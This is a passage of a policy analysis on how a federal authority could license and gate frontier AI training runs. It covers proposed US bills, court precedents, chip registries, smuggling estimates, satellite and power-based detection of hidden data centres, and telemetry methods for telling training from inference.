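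An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not use distillation to get around a refusal. Other parts of the bill would weaken a gate. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although algorithmic progress makes lowering it necessary. The bill would also override state law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's text also mentions requirements to obtain approval before training, so it would probably prevent a state from creating its own gate against catastrophic risk.

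The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, is mainly about models in use. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after an incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, so a delay would favour the authority. The bill does not specify a power to halt training, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered at least part of the Hugging Face incident, since some of the agents involved were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations.

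*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would stop far more. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. If the agency never produced them, the pause would continue, and an applicant could not train an advanced system however strong its evidence. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also permanently ban any system with a listed "precursor" trait, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors say today's models can already do this. If they are right, the bill would outlaw existing frontier models as well as restrict new ones.

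### Proposals for licences

None of these bills would require a routine licence for each training run. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closer. It proposes one licence for training large models, another for cloud companies and data centres above a certain computing speed, and a third for applications built on a licensed model. To get a training licence, a lab would have to present a plan for managing the risks, including a way to shut down a system that proved too dangerous. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.

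ControlAI proposes automatic approval for any application that closely resembles one already licensed and brings no significant increase in capability. This would save the authority a lot of work, but it applies only to the application licence. Extending it to training would be risky, because two runs with nearly identical plans can produce different models if one uses better data.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences could fit together. Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would get one to train a model there and later need another to offer the model to customers. Smith also considers requiring only a deployment licence, with conditions on how the lab had trained the model. That would be simpler, and labs that hoped to sell their models would have reason to comply. But it would not cover models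 used only inside the lab, and Smith warns that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before the lab applied for the licence.

### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's chief executive now supports a government power to block training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but sets out five principles for a federal law. Parekh notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

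1. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block releases, internal use or training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
4. Labs would wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

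The government's blocking power looks like a power to object, since officials would have to identify an unacceptable risk to the public. The capability thresholds are closer to a licence, because a lab that reached a threshold would have to show better safeguards before continuing. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would rather limit the compute labs use for AI research.

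The waiting period is also a gate, because it restricts what a lab may build with a finished model. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead.

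Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026). Separately, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

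Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

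He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, but this one is plausibly so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the eventual run can use better methods. An authority that refused a pretraining run but left the lab's research alone might likewise gain much less time than the refusal lasted.

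Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that 14-day waits for six more generations of models would total only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. A law would address that problem, at least among US companies, because it would bind them all. It would also take the decision away from Anthropic, which chose the length of its own delays and can end them whenever it likes.

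### Legal objections to prior approval

US courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing scheme and held that a censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a court. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A lab could argue that training a model is a step towards expression, so refusing a run restricts speech just as denying a newspaper ink would. If the courts agreed, a licensing scheme that put the burden of proof on the lab and treated the authority's silence as refusal would be at serious risk of being struck down.

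The government could reply that the permit depends on a computation's size and risk, not on the opinions a model might express. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks. The Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rule applied regardless of what people planned to say, but it did require clear standards and access to a court. The government's reply works well for a compute filter and for a refusal based on a model's ability to hack computers on its own. It is weaker if the authority refuses a run because the model might explain something dangerous.

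Labs might also object to losing the use of expensive property before a hearing, but the closest precedent favours the government. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines at once because the owners could get a hearing soon afterwards. A temporary refusal would not automatically entitle the lab to compensation either. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not in itself a taking of property. A permanent refusal that left a specialised data centre worthless would be harder to defend without compensation, though most of the applicant's chips could do other work.

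The administrative objections mostly concern how Congress writes the law. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic importance, so officials could not safely base a power to refuse training runs on an old statute about something else. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The statute should therefore define the risks and say which operations count towards the threshold. Vague terms are especially risky in a law with criminal penalties. *Reason* objects that the Sanders–Casar bill bans traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

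Even under a clear statute, a court can overturn a refusal that is arbitrary. This is a problem for the authority because it must decide before there is a model to test. Its best precedent is a nuclear licensing case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), in which the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The authority would still have to explain its prediction and answer the lab's evidence.

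Congress could also override state gates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would allow at most a very narrow override. A state gate would be a useful fallback if the federal authority were weak, but it would cover only companies within the state's reach.

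### The application from filing to finished model

Suppose Congress requires a licence for each run and another for the data centre. The applicant needs a full review because its strongest existing model is close to a level of concern. The timetable below is one workable design, assuming the authority approves every stage. The stages are based only on the number of pretraining operations.

| Day | Step | If the authority misses its deadline |
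|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab files its plan, risk assessment, security measures and test results | |
| 10 | The authority accepts the file as complete or lists what is missing | The file counts as complete |
| 50 | The lab confirms the final design | |
| 60 | The authority decides on training up to 10^26 FLOP | The run may not start, but the lab can ask a court to order a decision |
| 69 | The run reaches 10^26 and stops for tests | |
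| 79 | The authority decides on the rest of the run | The run remains stopped, with the same right to go to court |
| 115 | The run reaches 5 × 10^26, and tests take place while it continues | Training goes on |
| 160 | Pretraining ends and post-training begins | |
| 183 | Post-training ends and the waiting period begins | |
| 243 to 273 | The model may help to develop its successor | The wait ends unless the authority has extended it |

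The lab files early so that its chips can serve customers during the 60-day review. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the whole cluster idle would cost about $15 million a day, or more than $900 million over the review. Since the lab will not yet have a final design, the authority should review an outline first and reopen the question on day 50 only if the design has changed materially, for example if planned compute has risen by more than 30%.

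The run should stop at the first checkpoint because ten more days of training would add about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, taking the model past twice its approved compute before the authority decided. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same ten days would add only about 22%. Stopping again would gain less, so the authority could let training continue unless the tests revealed something alarming.

The lab would bear the burden of proof on days 60 and 79. To halt a stage it had already approved, the authority would have to justify the order, as the Secretary would under the FRONTIER Act. The lab could appeal any refusal to a court, which would have to hear the case quickly, but the lab could not train during the appeal. The data centre's licence would forbid the owner to supply chips for a stage without the authority's written approval.

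The waiting period would cover only research on making models more capable, and the lab could use the new model for safety work from day 183. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the lab could start using the model to help develop its successor on day 197, at least 46 days sooner. Releasing the model to the public would be a separate decision.

A refusal on day 79 would leave the lab with a model already trained with 10^26 FLOP. The permission granted on day 60 should therefore specify what happens to that checkpoint. It should at least require the lab to stop training the checkpoint, keep it out of capability research and account for every copy.

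## Tracking the chips so that no large cluster is hidden

A licence for data centres works only if the authority knows about every data centre that matters. Otherwise, if the authority refused the applicant's run on day 79, the applicant could copy the checkpoint to an unregistered cluster and carry on training.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break the rules must be monitored. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Nobody can check what a chip is computing without knowing that it exists, so tracking new chips and searching for hidden ones come first. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the authority has to search only once, when the system begins, but it must keep searching if new chips continue to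 go missing.

### A registry from factory to scrapyard

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count nearly every chip, and governments could halt production as a last resort if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The main gap is China, which makes some AI chips that a registry run by the United States and its allies would miss unless China took part.

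The manufacturer would open a record for each chip under its serial number. The companies that test, package, sell and install the chip would each add an entry. Both the buyer and the seller would report each sale, so a missing report would stand out. Owners of existing chips would declare them at the start, and the authority would compare these declarations with the manufacturers' sales records.

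Resale is harder to track than the first sale. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A registry limited to Nvidia's own sales would have missed those deliveries. A registry would also have to record who ultimately controls each buyer. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after its ownership moved to a newly created Singapore entity. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips using borrowed money, backed by a commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to be its main customer.

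Scrapping needs an entry too, and an inspector should watch the owner destroy any large batch. Otherwise an owner could write off working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. Inspectors should not rely on labels alone in this or any other inspection. Allen's written testimony to a House committee cited a 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other equipment to deceive inspectors.

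Such a registry would need to be very accurate. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so an error of 1% would leave some 200,000 unaccounted for, nearly two-thirds of the number the applicant needs. To keep the missing total below 10,000, the authority would have to account for more than 99.95% of them. But clerical errors would be scattered among thousands of owners, so the authority should worry most about gaps concentrated in one company or country.

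### Checks on cloud customers

The registry records who owns a chip, but labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Cloud companies already keep much of the missing information for billing, including the type of chip, the chip-hours each customer uses and the network that connects the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now, though each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a company runs for itself.

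Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, as banks do, by asking for the names of the owners and key staff and the purpose of the work. Ansari describes a scheme in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 40% utilisation, the proposed filter of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about seven million H100-hours, so a provider might send its first warning at two million. A customer could stay under that level by renting from several providers, so the authority should collect the totals from every provider and add them up for each customer.

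A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Ansari takes this requirement as evidence that such reporting is practical, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead the government. Customer checks have since returned through export law, under a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that requires Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

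### Checking where a chip is

A registry entry records where a chip should be. The authority can check it by visiting or by timing a signal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspections could start at once. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. The owner, or a foreign government, would have to let the inspectors in.

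A remote check needs no visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip must lie within

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 km of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 30 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location without revealing the exact building, which may make the method more acceptable to owners.

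The check proves where the key is, so it proves where the chip is only if the key is still inside it. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that if a large number of chips stopped answering at the same time, the authority would have reason to investigate. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for such checks and can't acquire it later. The authority would have to rely on inspections for those chips until they wore out, unless a second processor installed beside them could run the checks, which Scher and Thiergart think possible.

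### What satellites and power records can find

The registry covers only recorded chips, so the authority also has to look for unrecorded ones. Public information identifies the owners of most chips but not their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Another 1.12 million are counted in China's total without a named owner, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

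The 15% figure overstates the problem for a government, because Epoch AI catalogued only large sites it could confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A regulator that knew who owned the chips could demand the address. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This is a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is about three times the size of the applicant's cluster.

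Seen from above, a data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but the site uses about 10 MW, all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat takes cooling towers or large chillers, which would be very unusual for so small a building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller clusters use equipment that is also found on hospitals, supermarkets and offices.

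The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time that each site would need at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visibility from above | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 290 days | 8 years |
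| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outside equipment | 8 years | 79 years |

A facility near the detection limit could therefore cross California's threshold in less than ten months. The problem will grow as the authority lowers its filter and as newer chips do more computing with the same 10 MW.

The figure of 10 MW rests on a small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. Four misses are also weak evidence of what a better program could do. Finding every large data centre in the test doesn't show how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge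 that they depend on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The cooling equipment gives an independent reason to expect detection to weaken at about this size, so the figure is plausible as a rough guide.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a training cluster draws power day and night, whereas an office uses much less after dark. But an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide continuously use more than 10 MW, as do aluminium smelters, chip factories and many cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other activity as AI training. A power record is too weak to prove a violation, so the authority should use it as a reason to ask questions or visit.

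Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could complete the applicant's run in 290 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on searches for secret data centres. The evidence supports this approach, but a registry started now cannot account for chips that disappeared earlier.

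### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing capacity and more than twice what the applicant needs.

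Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, and got about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, allowed for buyers who did not use dealers, and got about 700,000. The final estimate blends the two.

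Both calculations are uncertain. Known allegations add up to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the first result depends heavily on a guess that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Two other estimates of how many chips were smuggled fall within Epoch AI's range, but they provide limited confirmation because Epoch AI's dealer calculation borrows from one of them, by the Center for a New American Security, and the other also builds on that centre's work.

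The individual cases are easier to assess. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A registry would make this comparison between purchases and installed chips routine. Trade statistics allow a similar check on whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

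On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed did so (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is investigating. McGuire observes that Huang did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed, which left the most important question open.

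Much of the hardware in the smuggling total may be scattered rather than held in one hidden cluster. Reporters found many dealers who sold dozens, hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it joined an agreement and ordered the owners to register. A US authority acting alone would have much more trouble tracing them. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave none of the formal records that financial and supply-chain investigations depend on.

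### The Chip Security Act and the new export rules

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill is not yet law, but *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) describes a plan to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass three such measures by the end of the year.

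The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose remote location checks, on-site audits or other methods. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a smuggler prepare for each visit. The objection is sound, and especially serious given the copied serial numbers. A smuggler would find it much harder to deceive auditors who arrive unannounced.

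The chip industry questions whether remote checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is only modest evidence that the checks are feasible, and it does not show how well they would resist a skilled attacker.

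Even if it passes, the bill will give a gating authority only part of what it needs. It concerns chips abroad, so it would not reveal an unregistered cluster in Texas. It also would not count how many chips one owner has in one place, because its purpose is to detect illegal diversion. Congress would have to require a domestic registry separately.

The Commerce Department has tightened its own rules. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report the shipment. The rule also covers foreign data centres that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the bureau that enforces export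 controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Both the licences and the exemption reports would be useful entries in a registry.

### Training spread over small sites

A registry that covers only large clusters would miss a training run spread over many sites, each too small to need registration. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that such a run would be less efficient and more expensive, since sites with slow connections waste some of their computing power and the operation needs more hardware and staff. The penalty grows with the size of the run. These estimates extrapolate well beyond published experiments, so the costs at the frontier are uncertain, and they may fall because labs are working on better methods.

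The paper rates six countermeasures against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
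| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The registry rates well because it counts individual chips, wherever they are. Spreading out a run also requires more chips, so the developer has more purchases to explain. The rating assumes that most chips are registered and can prove their location, so it describes a future system better than today's. A developer could still mix registered chips with old or smuggled ones.

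Existing proposals define a reportable cluster by its speed. Registering clusters by memory as well would close a gap, because memory limits how large a model a site can hold. If the authority registered every site that exceeded a limit on either speed or memory, an evader would have to use more sites or accept a worse model. The paper estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP model by about half. That would deter a company with a legal alternative but probably not a determined government. Ordinary workstations would stay well below the limit.

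More sites mean more staff who might report the operation. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Similar rewards could go to people who report unlicensed training. More sites also make short-notice inspections more useful, because evidence from one site can lead to the rest. The inspectors should visit the suspected sites at the same time, since a run may survive the loss of a few. Financial investigators could look for companies that split large chip purchases into small ones, much as they already look for suspicious bank transactions.

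Barnett suggests internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, though he accepts that a competent adversary might defeat this. The paper is more pessimistic, because most traffic is encrypted and training traffic doesn't have to stand out. Barnett's other suggestion, to register smaller clusters, would work better but bring many more harmless businesses under supervision.

### A listed company and a hostile state

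A domestic regulator has a much easier job than treaty inspectors. If the applicant is a publicly traded US company, the authority could require its executives to declare every cluster it owns or rents, with penalties for lying, and check the list against supplier invoices, cloud bills and electricity contracts. H100s cost about $25,000 each in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would cost about $250 million before the building and power, and the company would have to conceal the spending from its auditors as well as the authority. Satellites would help a little. The harder domestic cases are foreign subsidiaries, computing rented abroad and companies the authority has never heard of.

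A hostile state could order its utilities, cloud companies and chip owners to give false information. It could also refuse inspections and close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, leaving other countries with only satellites, intelligence and any records held outside its borders. Barnett adds that states may stockpile chips before an agreement begins, or keep them at military sites closed to rivals. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it wasn't hiding any chips. A state could also have the money and skill to extract the keys that location checks rely on. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware can resist every attack by a state.

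A treaty would also need a realistic detection limit. If its members could reliably find only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could train a model undetected in 90 days with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is thirty times the filter proposed for domestic use.

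## Checking what the declared chips are computing

A registry records where the applicant's chips are, but not what they are computing. Suppose the applicant has registered all of its 620,000 H100-equivalents, and says that 320,000 are training the approved model and the other 300,000 are serving customers. The authority has to check that the approved run is what the lab says it is, and that the remaining chips are not training something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because a lab could describe a run falsely or leave it out of its declarations. The authority needs both checks because a lab that wanted to cheat would choose whichever method was easier to get away with.

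Checking the second claim requires a lot of precision. A 90-day run at the proposed filter of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200 chips. That is about 1% of the applicant's other chips, so the authority would have to account for roughly 99% of those chips' time.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use a chip differently. Inference runs only the forward pass, while training also runs a backward pass and updates the weights. The chips in a large training run work in step. About once a second they compute, exchange results and start again, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle.

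Nvidia's chips already have counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings, known as telemetry, are enough to recognise training. They sampled nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time and separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work.

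Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguises it had not encountered. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises and retrained the classifier on them, then measured its accuracy on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its training data. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases, which they had designed with full knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. That is encouraging for frontier runs, although the largest machines tested had only eight chips.

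A 3% false-alarm rate is high for a large fleet. If all 300,000 of the applicant's other chips were actually serving customers, one round of readings would still flag about 9,200 of them. The authority should ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of connected chips that keep triggering them for hours. Even then, a lawful job that resembles training could set off alarms on every chip running it, so an alarm, like a power record, is only a reason to investigate.

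The other weakness is that the operator's own software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the counters resist tampering, that the chip signs its readings, and that the operator cannot replace the monitoring software. A cloud company monitoring a customer can come close to meeting these conditions, but an authority monitoring a lab that owns its data centre can't unless the chips have new security features.

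### Measuring power from outside the chip

The authority could attach its own sensors to the power cables instead of relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

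The researchers then recorded 680 samples of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds of disguise that were new to it, but only 48% to 88% of a fourth. Adding a rule that detected the weight update raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a lab that used them would need many more chips or much more time.

A classifier of this kind depends on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to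 give a reliable rate, but at that rate 300,000 chips would produce about 34,000 false alarms an hour, so the authority would again have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

This method also depends on a trustworthy reference recording. If the lab trains a model while the authority makes the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. The authority should therefore choose and supervise the work that runs during the recording.

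Probes on every chip would be expensive, but a single meter can cover a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the regular cycle of training, allowing for changes in the cycle's speed. Using five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate, or about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute.

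These results come from a simulated data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle could set off the alarm. The training job also accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so the method might work well during the ten-day stop after day 69, when the authority needs to know whether the main run has stopped. It would be much less useful for finding a secret run on 1% of the chips, especially beside an approved run with a similar cycle.

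The authority could also use energy to estimate how much computation took place, whatever its purpose. Every operation takes energy, but the amount depends on the numerical precision, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty could conceal. Based on energy alone, the limit is

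β = h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

Here β is the largest share of the machine's capacity C that hidden computation could use and still be consistent with the meter reading. The declared work uses a share h of that capacity, and each of its operations uses between r_min and r_max of energy. r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by cooling, idling and other overheads. The time left over from the declared work sets a second limit on hidden computation.

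Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's whole declared capacity. β can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. If the authority can also re-run the declared work, measure the energy it takes and restrict how the chips operate, β falls to 0.059. Over 90 days, 5.9% of the theoretical capacity of the applicant's other chips is about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, fourteen times the proposed filter. This is an upper limit on what the meter would leave unexplained, and a lab might not be able to hide nearly that much. Still, power readings alone cannot establish the second claim.

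### When training includes inference

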